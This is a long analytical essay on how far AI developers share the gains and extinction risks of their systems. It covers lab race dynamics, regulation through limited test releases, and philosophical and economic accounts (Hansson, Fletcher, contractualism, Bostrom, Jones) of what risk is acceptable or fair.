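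The Chicago researchers suggest that a company may support rules for the whole industry out of self-interest, because the rules free it from having to cut back on safety to keep up with rivals. In the five-lab example, every founder would gain 6.6 units on average from a ban that all five had to obey, so a purely selfish founder would campaign for one.

But the companies' change of position also fits Barnett's view that the trouble is mainly ignorance. Developers who learn that a danger is closer than they thought should want to slow down, whether or not they were in a trap before. A warning about the next six months sounds like a new estimate of the risk. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted a slower race in 2025, when Barnett saw no lobbying.

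Some of the proposals would also help Anthropic against its competitors. In September, Amodei suggested that the United States seek cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Those controls are meant to slow Chinese developers, and a company that felt no pressure to race could also support them. Calling for legislation in an essay also takes much less money and political influence than working to get it passed.

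Anthropic set itself back by unilaterally delaying the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. A passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) calls this delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The founders in the five-lab example would never delay alone, so that example is too simple for Anthropic. The company may care about other people's losses, or it may hope that competitors will follow.

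Amodei hopes to spread caution through a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a company's responsible practices attract talented employees and other companies copy those practices to compete for talent. He says these recruits have helped spread safety practices through the industry. The recruiting advantage gives a company a private reward for caution, which the founders in the example do not have. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

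Even if Barnett's test were perfectly accurate, it would not close the gap between developers and the public. Suppose the five founders each had the 33% threshold of the founder in the first example. They would be content with a joint risk of 9.6% and see no reason to lobby for restraint. The public, with a threshold of 2%, would still want them to stop. If the companies did not lobby, that would therefore show only that they were satisfied with their own pace.

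The reaction to Amodei's essay suggests that companies and outsiders can want different things even after companies ask for limits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an agreement with China. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement. He and Amodei also disagree about how hard safety is, so their dispute doesn't prove that Anthropic puts its own gains first.

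### Gains that developers do not capture

Developers' decisions leave out benefits to other people as well as harms, which could make them too cautious or too slow. If AI companies keep only 2.2% of the value they create, as Nordhaus estimated for past innovators, a company deciding whether to build a system counts only a small part of the good it could do.

Generative AI already gives people value that developers do not collect. Someone who would pay $100 a month for a chatbot but pays $20 keeps $80 of value, which economists call consumer surplus. Someone who uses a free version keeps the full value. If the chatbot helps identify a friend's medical problem, the friend may also benefit without being a customer.

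This supports Barnett's doubt that society would want a much slower pace. A company that earns little from the cures its system makes possible may invest too little in finding them, which could offset some of the pressure to race. However, a developer that receives a small share of the gain will be too cautious about a risky release only if it bears a larger share of the loss.

Suppose a system has a possible gain of 10 and a possible loss of 100, so the world's threshold is about 9%. If the developer keeps 2.2% of the gain and the law makes it pay for all of the harm, it weighs a gain of 0.22 against a loss of 100, and its threshold is about 0.2%. At a risk of 1%, it would hold back a system that would bring the world 8.9 units on average. The law could correct this by rewarding the developer for benefits it can't charge for. Reducing its liability to 2.2% of the harm would also restore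 the 9% threshold, but victims would then bear almost all of their losses.

Extinction gives the opposite result. In the previous section's example, ten million insiders divide 2.2% of the gains among themselves and share the rest equally with everyone else. They receive about 2.3% of the total gain but make up only 0.125% of the people who would die. If the total gain and loss are the same and a dollar is worth the same to everyone, their threshold is about 65%. They are far too willing to take the risk, even though outsiders receive nearly all of the benefit.

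The same company could therefore be too cautious about releasing one system and too willing to release another. It might withhold a medical chatbot for fear of lawsuits over bad advice, then release a more powerful system that could kill everyone, because no lawsuit could follow. To know which error is more common, we would need to know innovators' average share of the harm as well as their average share of the benefits.

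### A tax when developers and regulators disagree

The usual remedy for a harmful externality is a tax equal to the harm. This works less well if the developer also underestimates the harm. That case combines the externality with Barnett's knowledge problem, which he wanted to keep separate. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies this combination in an economic model with one developer, many identical households and two periods.

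In the first period, the developer can sell its system to everyone, or to a limited group as a test. In the second, it can decide, based on what it has learned, whether to sell more widely or withdraw the system. The system may harm its users, and this risk lowers what they are willing to pay. It may also harm everyone else, and this wider harm grows with the number of users. The model allows for decider overlap, because the developer can suffer from the wider harm as much as any one household.

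Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there are 1,000 households and the system is worth 10 units to each user after allowing for the harm to that user. The developer charges 10, so it keeps all of the value. Let *h* be the wider harm that each additional user is expected to do to each household and to the developer. The developer counts only the harm to itself, so it sells as long as *h* is no more than 10. A planner who counted everyone would compare the value of 10 with a total harm of 1,001 × *h* and allow sales only if *h* were no more than about 0.01. The developer therefore accepts about 1,000 times as much harm per user as the planner would, even though it is exposed like everyone else.

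If the developer and the regulator expect the same harm, a tax solves the problem. After harm occurs, the regulator makes the developer pay for the harm to households. Expecting this, the developer weighs the same total harm as the planner and makes the same choice.

Suppose the regulator expects *h* to be 0.02, while the developer expects 0.005. The regulator thinks each sale will do about 20 units of harm, twice what the system is worth to its user. The developer expects to pay only about 5 in tax, so it goes ahead. If the regulator is right, the developer will owe more tax than it expected, but the harm will already have happened.

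A regulator could instead charge 20 for each sale in advance, based on its own estimate. This would stop the developer from selling the system widely, but it would not correct how many people the developer tests it on. A test is valuable because it may reveal that the system is safe enough to sell to everyone. An optimistic developer thinks this is more likely than the regulator does, so it wants to test the system on more people than is best by the regulator's estimate. To correct this, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to each developer's optimism, which it cannot observe. If it asked, developers would pretend to be pessimistic, because pessimists pay less. A single tax rate could be right on average but would usually be wrong for any particular developer.

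Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator instead control how many people can use the product. When the uncertainty is low, the regulator lets the developer sell to everyone. When it is high, the regulator limits how many people take part in a test, then uses the results to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because even the most optimistic developer must obey the limit. In the model, this produces the best possible result, which no ordinary tax per sale can do.

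They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of voluntary testing of this kind. Developers in the paper's model also test voluntarily, but only when the danger to themselves is high enough, and on more people than the planner would choose. They compare the European Union's supervised testing to their proposed policy, and the United States' greater reliance on lawsuits after harm occurs to the tax on actual damage. They argue that the American approach works better when developers know much more than regulators and the two disagree little about the risk.

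The case for their policy depends on whose estimate of the risk is right. They assume that developers are at least as optimistic as society, and they judge every outcome by society's beliefs. If the developer's lower estimate were correct, the regulator would block a useful system. Barnett warns that regulators with a veto could make this kind of error and stop good projects. The tests would reduce the disagreement, since both sides see the results, but some would remain.

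They also assume that the developer keeps everything its users would be willing to pay. If it kept only Nordhaus's 2.2%, it would receive 0.22 for a system worth 10. A tax equal to the full harm would then discourage many worthwhile releases, even if the developer and regulator agreed about the danger. Direct approval avoids part of this problem, because the regulator can count the users' gains. But approval cannot make a developer release a system that would earn it too little.

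Taxes on actual damage fail completely if the disaster leaves nobody to collect them. Guerreiro and colleagues study a milder case, in which the tax can't exceed the developer's sales revenue. The developer then ignores any harm beyond that amount, so the tax fails even when everyone agrees about the risk. Their policy of testing and approval still works because the regulator acts before the wider release.

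Testing helps less when a release cannot be reversed. The model's best policy is then to allow systems whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and forbid the others. The model also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, which suits fraud or political manipulation better than extinction. A system that could copy itself onto other computers might do as much damage during a test with 1,000 users as after a full release, in which case limiting the number of users would protect nobody.

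## When a shared risk is fair to those exposed

If the people who gain from AI also bear its risks, that helps answer the complaint that insiders unfairly endanger outsiders for their own benefit. It does less to correct developers' incentives. If a release improves the prospects of everyone it endangers, the developer can tell each of them that the risk was worth taking for their own sake. Whether that is enough depends on what makes it fair to endanger someone, which philosophers and lawyers have mostly debated using examples from cars, factories and aircraft.

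### Hansson's principle

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to danger by other people. This right is overridden when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, defends this principle against two simpler views. One is that a risk is acceptable whenever the total benefit outweighs the total risk. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will then have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbors a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman results in 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas results in 10, so judging by total risk, the manager should send him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could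 refuse, because it would be unfair to put so much danger on one person.

The opposite view is that nobody may endanger anyone else without consent. This would give every resident of a town a veto over every car in it and over every neighbor's coal fire, and Hansson expects the result to be "a society of stalemates". He looks for a rule between these extremes by trying five in turn:

1. *A risk is acceptable if it brings a greater benefit to anyone.* A factory could then endanger its neighbors whenever customers elsewhere gained enough.
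2. *The benefit must go to the person at risk.* This would stop nearly all traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car trip.
3. *The benefit may also come from an arrangement in which several people face the same risk.* People can now let one another drive, but they can't exchange different kinds of risk. Suppose a factory near one town makes a product that only the people of a second town use, while a factory near the second town makes a product that only the first town uses. Each town benefits from the other's danger, and the rule still forbids both factories.
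4. *The risk must be part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage.* This permits both factories. It also permits a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.
5. *The system must also be equitable.* The lower class can now demand a fair share of the advantages.

Hansson calls the fifth rule preliminary and says it needs further specification. Applying it to AI shows where.

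The right protects people from danger that others impose, so it doesn't cover the risks developers take with their own lives. Hansson remarks that risking your own life to earn a fortune is morally different from risking someone else's. A founder who accepts a 5% chance of dying wrongs nobody, but accepting that risk doesn't entitle the founder to impose it on the neighbors.

Driving has licenses, speed limits and compulsory insurance, and most adults can take part on the same terms. The "system" that an AI release belongs to is harder to identify, and one company's decision to release a product looks more like a single trip. A defender of developers could argue that AI is part of a larger exchange, in which someone who gains little from AI gains from vaccines or air travel that put other people at risk. Hansson's fourth and fifth rules allow this kind of exchange. But the two factory towns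 expose each other to small dangers and can continue for years, whereas extinction would end the exchange before anyone could reciprocate.

Whether a release works to outsiders' advantage depends on what it is compared with. In the running example, outsiders gain 1 unit on average at a 1% risk of disaster, compared with no release. Suppose stronger safeguards would halve the risk but reduce everyone's benefit by 5%. Outsiders would then gain about 1.4 units on average, while insiders' average gain would fall from 7.9 units to about 7.6. Both versions are better for outsiders than no release, so if that is the right comparison, a developer could choose the riskier version and still say that it works to outsiders' advantage.

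The same example shows how much is left for the equity requirement to settle. When the risk is 5%, outsiders need a gain of about 5.2 units to break even but receive only 2. Insiders could promise outsiders another 3.2 units if the system succeeds. Outsiders would then be no worse off on average, and insiders would keep the whole net benefit of 4.5 units. This transfer barely meets the fourth rule and leaves outsiders in much the same position as Hansson's lower class. A fair share would require a larger transfer, though Hansson gives no formula for its size.

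The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), which Hansson also wrote, adds that an equitable system may have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. That could count in favor of AI that cures diseases. It would then also matter whether sick people who are poor receive the cures.

### Three roles and seven questions

The claim that the same people gain and bear the risk leaves out the people who decide. Hansson and Hélène Hermansson later proposed a three-party model made up of the risk-exposed, the beneficiary and the decision-maker. The model examines each pair of roles through seven questions, which they tried out on decisions about railways. The table applies these questions to the release of an AI system that might cause human extinction.

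| Question | Answer for an AI release | Does overlap settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How much do the people at risk benefit from the exposure? | Most could benefit, by very different amounts | Largely, if the gains spread widely |
| 2. Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? | Doubtful, since insiders gain much more relative to what they could lose | Only proportional overlap would go far toward settling it |
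| 3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? | Yes, before release or after success, but not after extinction | No |
| 4. How far do the people at risk decide on the exposure? | Insiders decide, and almost everyone else has no direct say | No |
| 5. Do the people at risk have all the relevant information? | No. Developers publish safety frameworks, but typically without a numerical risk threshold | No |
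| 6. Are there people at risk whom nobody can inform or include? | Yes, such as infants and people born after the release | No |
| 7. Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? | Yes, through profit, status and influence | No, though the decision-maker is exposed too |

Group overlap speaks mainly to the first question. It's easy to think that decider overlap answers the fourth as well, but the fourth runs in the other direction. Nearly everyone who decides on a release is at risk, while only a tiny fraction of the people at risk decide. A king who rides into battle with his conscripts shares their danger, and they still had no choice about going. (Being subject to a power one has no control over may be a wrong of its own, which political philosophers call domination.)

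The sixth and seventh questions also interact. Parents who have an infant vaccinated decide for the infant, but they don't usually profit from the injection. An AI developer also decides for infants, and this is more worrying because the developer profits.

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) turned the model into a procedure for policymakers. One person can hold several roles, and the analyst looks for ethically problematic combinations. A patient choosing surgery holds all three roles. So does an AI developer, but the developer also makes the choice for billions of people who hold at most two. The analyst also examines power and considers people in secondary roles, such as experts and journalists. Hansson means the procedure to supplement an ordinary analysis of probabilities and harms, which a regulator would still need to know whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

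### Two aircraft and the house below

People can share both a danger and a benefit even when only some of them create the danger. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) argued that much of accident law depends on whether risks are reciprocal, meaning that people impose them on one another to roughly the same degree.

Two aircraft flying in the same area could collide, and each endangers the other about equally. An aircraft could also crash into a house, but the people inside do nothing to endanger the aircraft. Under the American legal guidelines of the time, pilots and aircraft owners had to pay for damage on the ground even if they had been careful, but after a collision in the air they had to pay the other side only if they had been negligent.

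Fletcher argues that people should bear, without compensation, the ordinary risks they all impose on each other. In his view, anyone harmed by a greater risk, of a different order from those they impose, is owed compensation. He contrasts this with an approach that compares an activity's total costs and benefits. Under that approach, the family in the house would bear its own loss if aviation did enough good.

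The aircraft case shows that a risk can be non-reciprocal even when the person in control shares the danger and the people at risk also benefit. Defenders of developers rely on these two kinds of overlap. The pilot would probably die in the crash, and the family may fly on holiday and receive packages by air, but all of the risk still comes from the aircraft.

AI labs are like the two aircraft in their relations with each other. Each of the five founders in the earlier race added about 2 percentage points to the danger facing the others, so none could easily complain of being singled out. Members of the public are like the family because they don't run projects that might kill the developers, even if they use AI every day and receive most of its benefits.

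Outsiders also endanger developers, for example by driving, but this doesn't offset the added risk from AI. Suppose a developer has a 1% lifetime chance of dying in a crash caused by another driver, which is as large as the risk from some of the AI systems in these examples. The developer also drives and endangers other drivers in return, so the driving risks already roughly balance.

Whether a risk is reciprocal depends on what is normal in a community. In the English case of *Rylands v. Fletcher*, water from a new reservoir flooded a neighboring coal mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay. The legal scholar George Fletcher thinks the result would have been different in textile country, where many landowners had mills and reservoirs that could flood each other. If nearly everyone ran powerful AI systems that endangered everyone else, the risk would become more reciprocal, but that would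 not make it small. Fletcher says that reciprocal risks can be grave, as they are among motorists, so a risk can be fair to those exposed and still be unwise to take.

His theory also doesn't require anyone to stop flying. An activity can be justified even if those responsible for it have to compensate the people it harms. In 1910 the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the case of a ship captain who had kept his vessel tied to another man's dock during a two-day storm because putting to sea would have been foolhardy. The court agreed that he had acted reasonably, but it still made the ship's owner pay $500 for the damage to the dock.

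Applied to AI, this would let developers release a useful system as long as they paid for the harm it did to outsiders. That could work for fraud or a damaged power grid, but not for extinction, which would leave no one to pay. Fletcher was writing about compensation and did not say what should happen when it is impossible. But if a one-sided risk is tolerable because the victims are paid, a developer who can never pay them needs some other justification.

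### Customers and investors who help create the risk

Defenders of developers could object that the public is less passive than the family in the house. Subscribers pay for chatbots, companies buy AI services, and savers own shares in chipmakers through their pension funds. Without that money, labs could not build such large systems. The family also pays for aviation when it buys a plane ticket, which slightly increases the number of aircraft flying over everyone's house.

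The point has some force among people who use AI about equally, because each customer's spending adds a little to a danger that all of them face. This is close to Fletcher's idea of reciprocity. But a farmer who has never used AI contributes nothing, and other people's contributions differ enormously in size. A lab will build the same system even if one subscriber cancels, but its chief executive can keep that system off the market, at least until a competitor builds something similar.

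The philosopher Aaron James has studied dangers that many people contribute to. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017), a response to his work, describes systemic risks as the product of connected actions that are not wrong in themselves and are each a negligible cause. James argues that exposing people to such a risk can be unjust even if no harm follows and no particular person is to blame. The participants together have a duty, which he calls collective due care, to take the precautions reasonably available to give each person at risk a favorable ratio of expected benefit to expected loss.

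Customers who pay for AI share a duty to make it safe, but they keep the right to object if it isn't. Similarly, a motorist whose taxes pay for roads can still complain that a dangerous bend has no guardrail. Subscribers can't test an AI system or set a standard for releasing one, so they have to meet their duty through bodies that can, such as governments and the AI companies themselves.

James's test applies to each person, so a large total benefit does not satisfy it. At a 5% risk, the world's expected benefit in the running example is 9.5 units and its expected loss is 5. For outsiders the expected benefit is 1.9 and the expected loss is 4.9. The participants would have to reduce the danger or give outsiders more of the benefit before going ahead. (Either would do, because the test concerns the ratio.)

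However, a lab's release doesn't fit the description of systemic risk very well. In the five-lab race, one release raised the risk from zero to 2%, which is far from negligible. The customers' spending may be a systemic contribution, but the lab makes a particular decision that endangers particular people. Investors fall between customers and labs. A nurse with a pension has little more influence than a subscriber, while a fund that finances a tenth of a lab's computing has considerable influence and also collects much more if the lab succeeds.

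### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualism, a moral theory developed mainly by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, offers the best argument that a risk can be fair when the people who gain from it also bear it. On this theory, an action is right if the person doing it could justify it to every individual affected. People's objections count individually and don't add up. A doctor who can either save Ann's life or cure other people's mild headaches should therefore save Ann, however many people have headaches, because none of them has as strong a claim as she does.

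Risk complicates this, because contractualists must decide whether to assess people's objections before or after the outcome is known. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, points out that almost nothing people do is certain in advance to harm anyone. Even a gun aimed at someone's head might misfire. Ex post contractualists judge a choice by the objections people would have once they knew how things had turned out. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view, which judges a choice by each person's prospects when it is made.

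Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the difference through one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless a health authority produces one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyzes one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed and fails for 1,000 whose names the authority already knows.

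About 1,000 children will die under either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3. An ex post contractualist looks ahead to those deaths and chooses Vaccine 1, since dying is much worse than losing the use of a leg. Frick prefers Vaccine 2. If full health has a value of 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8, and death 0, then Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 on average to each child and Vaccine 1 only 8. Anyone who cared about just one of the children would therefore choose Vaccine 2. The authority can tell all of them, including those who will die, that it did what was best for them given what it knew. It could not say this to the 1,000 named children under Vaccine 3.

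A developer whose system improved everyone's prospects could say the same to everyone it endangered. At a 1% risk, if outsiders shared the group's gain and loss equally, each would be better off on average with the release. It may matter for other reasons that everyone would die together, but this doesn't change any one person's prospects.

The risk of extinction even avoids a difficulty in the vaccine case, where about 1,000 children die under Vaccine 2 so that the others can keep the use of both legs. If an AI system causes extinction, nobody survives to benefit from the deaths, and if it doesn't, nobody has died of it. This supports the claim that a release does not sacrifice outsiders to insiders, but only for disasters that kill everyone.

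James described a dilemma for contractualists in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If they consider objections ex post, they can hardly justify any public policy, because most policies eventually harm someone. If they consider only ex ante objections, it is unclear how their advice differs from adding up harms and benefits. The advice is the same when everyone has the same prospects, because an AI release that is good for the average person is good for each person. It differs when prospects are unequal, as they almost certainly are for AI.

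### What averages and ignorance can hide

Suppose half of the outsiders receive all 2 units of the outsiders' gain, perhaps because only their countries can afford the new treatments, while each half bears 49 of the 98 units of loss. At a 1% risk, outsiders together still gain 1 unit on average, but the first half gains about 1.5 units and the second half loses about 0.5. A developer could not honestly cite the overall average to tell people in the second half that the release was in their interest.

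This release fails Hansson's principle because the system does not work to the advantage of everyone it exposes to risk. Frick's view is more permissive. When a choice improves some people's prospects and worsens others', Frick compares the strongest individual objection on each side. Each person in the first half would lose about three times as much from canceling the release as each person in the second half would lose from going ahead, so the release could proceed. But the justification for exposing some people to risk is now that others have more to gain.

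An average can also look fair only because nobody has checked who will lose. Rüger illustrates this with a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of which have extra-heavy glass. The villain will shoot either at the one ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 heavy ones, where flying glass will slightly but permanently disfigure the hostages. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that the villain should shoot at the heavy boxes, because Zeta's life matters more than any one person's scars.

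Now suppose the boxes are opaque. Each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box. If death has a value of 0, disfigurement 9.5 and full health 10, shooting at the ordinary box has an expected value of about 9.62 for each hostage, and shooting at the others about 9.52. The ex ante view now favors killing whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger finds this unacceptable, because making the boxes opaque does not change what will happen to anyone. A proponent of the ex ante view could accept the result, because every hostage who didn't know which box they were in would prefer it.

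A developer could be in a similar position if it had figures showing which countries would never receive a system's benefits and chose not to look at them. Frick gives a partial answer in a related vaccine case, where he excuses the authority's ignorance because identifying the children who would die would cost too much. A developer that could find out cheaply would not have that excuse. The ex ante justification therefore seems to carry a duty to investigate who gains and who doesn't before relying on an average.

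*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* instead proposes discounting people's objections only for objective risk, not for ignorance. Someone is already in the ordinary box, so that person's objection would count in full. This rule is harder to apply to AI. Training may largely settle whether a system is dangerous, in which case a developer's estimate of "1%" mostly reflects what the developer doesn't know. If the developer had to set that ignorance aside, it would have no usable figure.

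Frick's view can also favor saving one person over preventing more deaths, which is awkward for anyone who wants to protect the public. Suppose a miner named Jones is trapped, and the money needed to save him could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average. Frick would still rescue Jones, because Jones faces certain death and each of the others can object only to a 2-percentage-point difference in risk. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that his view then goes too far and that other moral principles must supplement it. Rüger doubts that contractualism remains very valuable as a theory if it depends on other principles in this way.

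The same reasoning can favor a founder over a whole community. In the earlier community of 1,000, success is worth half a life to the founder and 2% of a life to everyone else. The risk is 1%, and safeguards would halve it but reduce everyone's gain by a tenth. With the safeguards, the founder would lose about 0.042 of a life on average, and each of the others would gain about 0.003. Together the others would gain the equivalent of about three lives. But the founder has the largest individual objection, so the safeguards would fail on a view that simply compares such objections.

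A contractualist could reply that the founder is far better off than everyone else with or without the safeguards, so the founder's objection to losing a little of that advantage should count for less. This seems right, and it means that fairness depends on the size of people's shares, as Hansson argued, and not only on whether each person's prospects improve.

A person may have a complaint later even if taking the risk improved their prospects. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims of useful but risky activities should receive reasonable compensation. If criminals use an AI system to empty a customer's bank account, the developer could say that the release had improved that customer's prospects. The captain in the storm had a good reason to stay at the dock, but the court still ordered payment for the damage.

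## How much risk people would accept if they shared both gain and loss

Many objections to releasing a dangerous AI system arise because some people gain more than others for the same risk. Suppose instead that everyone gains the same amount if superintelligence works and loses the same amount if it kills everyone, and that a single decision determines whether it is released, so no lab can race another. There is then proportional overlap, so people who agree about the odds and feel the same way about risk have the same risk threshold, and none of them can complain that the release favors someone else.

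If people shared both the gains and the risks of AI, they would still have to decide whether to go ahead. Researchers' estimates of the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe in that case range from 97% to a few in a million. Much of the difference comes from what they assume people would gain.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison might live several more months without surgery, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. Surgery concentrates much of the risk in one day but could add many years in better health.

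His simplest calculation applies this reasoning to everyone now alive. The average person has about 40 years left. Suppose superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. People would then live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If *x* is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy when

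(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The earlier threshold formula gives the same answer. A successful launch adds 1,360 years and a disaster takes away 40, so the threshold is 1,360/1,400, or about 97%.

The limit is much lower if the gain is modest. If superintelligence added only 20 years, people would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Even a gain of about 4.4 years would be enough to leave life expectancy unchanged at a 10% chance of extinction, since 90% of 44.4 is 40.

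The calculation assumes that a safe launch is sure to bring the cures. If it instead had only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40, they could expect 176 years on average, and the limit would be about 77%. When the possible gain is this large, doubts about the medicine reduce the limit less than one might expect. The limit also varies with age and income, so these figures describe only an average person.

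### Waiting for a safer operation

Most patients can delay surgery. If surgeons are improving, it may be better to wait, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom adds the option to wait in his next model, where people have about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before the launch.

Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, which is well worth a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. Each further year lowers the risk by less. After about nine years, the risk is about 19%, and another year would lower it by only about 2 points. People would lose about as much by dying before they could benefit, so that is the best time to launch if they want to live as long as possible.

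The best wait doesn't consistently get longer or shorter as research speeds up. If research cut an initial 50% risk by 1% a year, people should launch at once, because they would gain little by waiting. If it cut the risk by 90% a year, they should wait less than two years, because most of the work would soon be done. Very long waits make sense when the initial risk is extreme and progress is slow. If the risk started at 95% and fell by 1% a year, the best wait would be about 31 years.

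Bostrom then assumes that people give less weight to a year of life the later it comes (discounting), that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, and that extra years matter less to people who already expect many (risk aversion). Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, although their life expectancy would be the same either way.

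The table adds these assumptions one at a time, using Bostrom's formulas. Safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year throughout.

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking if the choice is now or never | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Plus discounting at 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
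| Plus life twice as good afterward | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Plus moderate risk aversion | 61% | About 1 year | 8.4 years |

The 97% limit therefore depends heavily on people caring as much about a year of life in the distant future as about next year. Discounting future years at 3% cuts the limit by more than half. But the risk people accept is not small in any row. Even in the second row, where the waits are longest, people launch when the chance of extinction is about 15%.

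Research may also speed up once developers have a finished system to study, then slow down after they have made the easy improvements. Bostrom therefore favors moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by pushing the work into secret military programs or by becoming permanent.

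People would have reason to wait longer for safer AI if doctors found another way to slow aging. Bostrom gives the example of a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline, expected within five years. People would then be no more likely to die during a 50-year wait than they are in under ten years at present death rates. The surgery comparison would then be weaker, because the patient's condition would be less deadly.

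### One person standing in for everyone

Bostrom's basic calculation follows one average person. Economists often use a similar device called a representative agent, an imaginary person whose income, life expectancy and preferences stand for the whole population. A model built this way assumes that the people who gain are the same people who bear the risk, since one person both enjoys the gains and dies in the disaster.

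In Jones's model of growth and extinction, everyone gains and loses alike. The number of people appears on both sides of the condition for using AI and cancels out, so the best choice is the same for one person as for eight billion.

### More money or more years

Jones's rule is to keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption, equals the growth rate that AI brings divided by the yearly risk of extinction. For Americans today, that value is about six. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the ratio is 10, so people should use AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption, which takes 40 years in the best plan mentioned earlier. With a 2% risk, the ratio is 5, already below six, so that plan has no years of AI.

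How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption shrinks, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. People would then have to become 55 times richer, which is why it takes 40 years, and would run a total extinction risk of about 33%. With a coefficient of 2, extra consumption can't raise satisfaction above a fixed ceiling. People then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%.

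In a second version of the model, the risk that AI kills everyone arises only once, at the start. The table shows the highest risk worth taking for each of three possible rewards.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth a year | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

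For people with a coefficient of 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies only a slightly higher risk than 10% growth does. Halving the death rate matters far more. It doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and with Jones's discount rate it would justify a 25% risk even if nobody became any richer. He explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", since both change how many years people live.

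This explains much of the apparent disagreement between Jones and Bostrom. In Bostrom's basic model, people gamble 40 years of life to win 1,360 more. In the first two columns of Jones's table, they gamble their lives to win extra consumption, which soon adds little to their well-being. Someone who thinks AI will mainly make people richer should accept much less risk than someone who thinks it will cure aging, even if they agree about everything else.

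*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also uses a representative person and considers gains in consumption. It compares ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with the much faster growth that might follow if AI took over the main economic decisions. People enjoy that faster growth if the AI's aims match human interests; otherwise, everyone dies at once.

Suppose growth would reach 30% a year and people discount the future by 1% a year. The highest risk worth taking is then 69% with a coefficient of 1, but about seven in a million with a coefficient of 2. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner acting for humanity would often prefer not to develop such AI if nobody could eliminate the risk.

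Their second figure is about 10,000 times lower than the 7.1% that Jones finds for unlimited consumption with the same coefficient. The difference comes mostly from how much satisfaction people are assumed to have already. Jones bases the value of life on the figures American policymakers use, and with a coefficient of 2 this implies that Americans already have six-sevenths of the satisfaction that consumption could give. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against a subsistence minimum, and their results imply that it starts at about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level people already have about 99.998% of the possible satisfaction, so more consumption would add almost nothing.

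On those assumptions, a year of life would be worth about 47,000 years of consumption instead of six. Hardly anyone behaves as if that were true, since people drive to shops and take dangerous jobs for higher pay. The figure of seven in a million is therefore a poor guide to what real people would accept. With more plausible numbers, Jones's model still implies that strongly risk-averse people should not gamble their lives for more consumption.

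### What the same people would pay for safety

A risk can be worth taking and also worth reducing. A patient who would accept a 5% chance of dying in surgery would still pay for a better surgeon.

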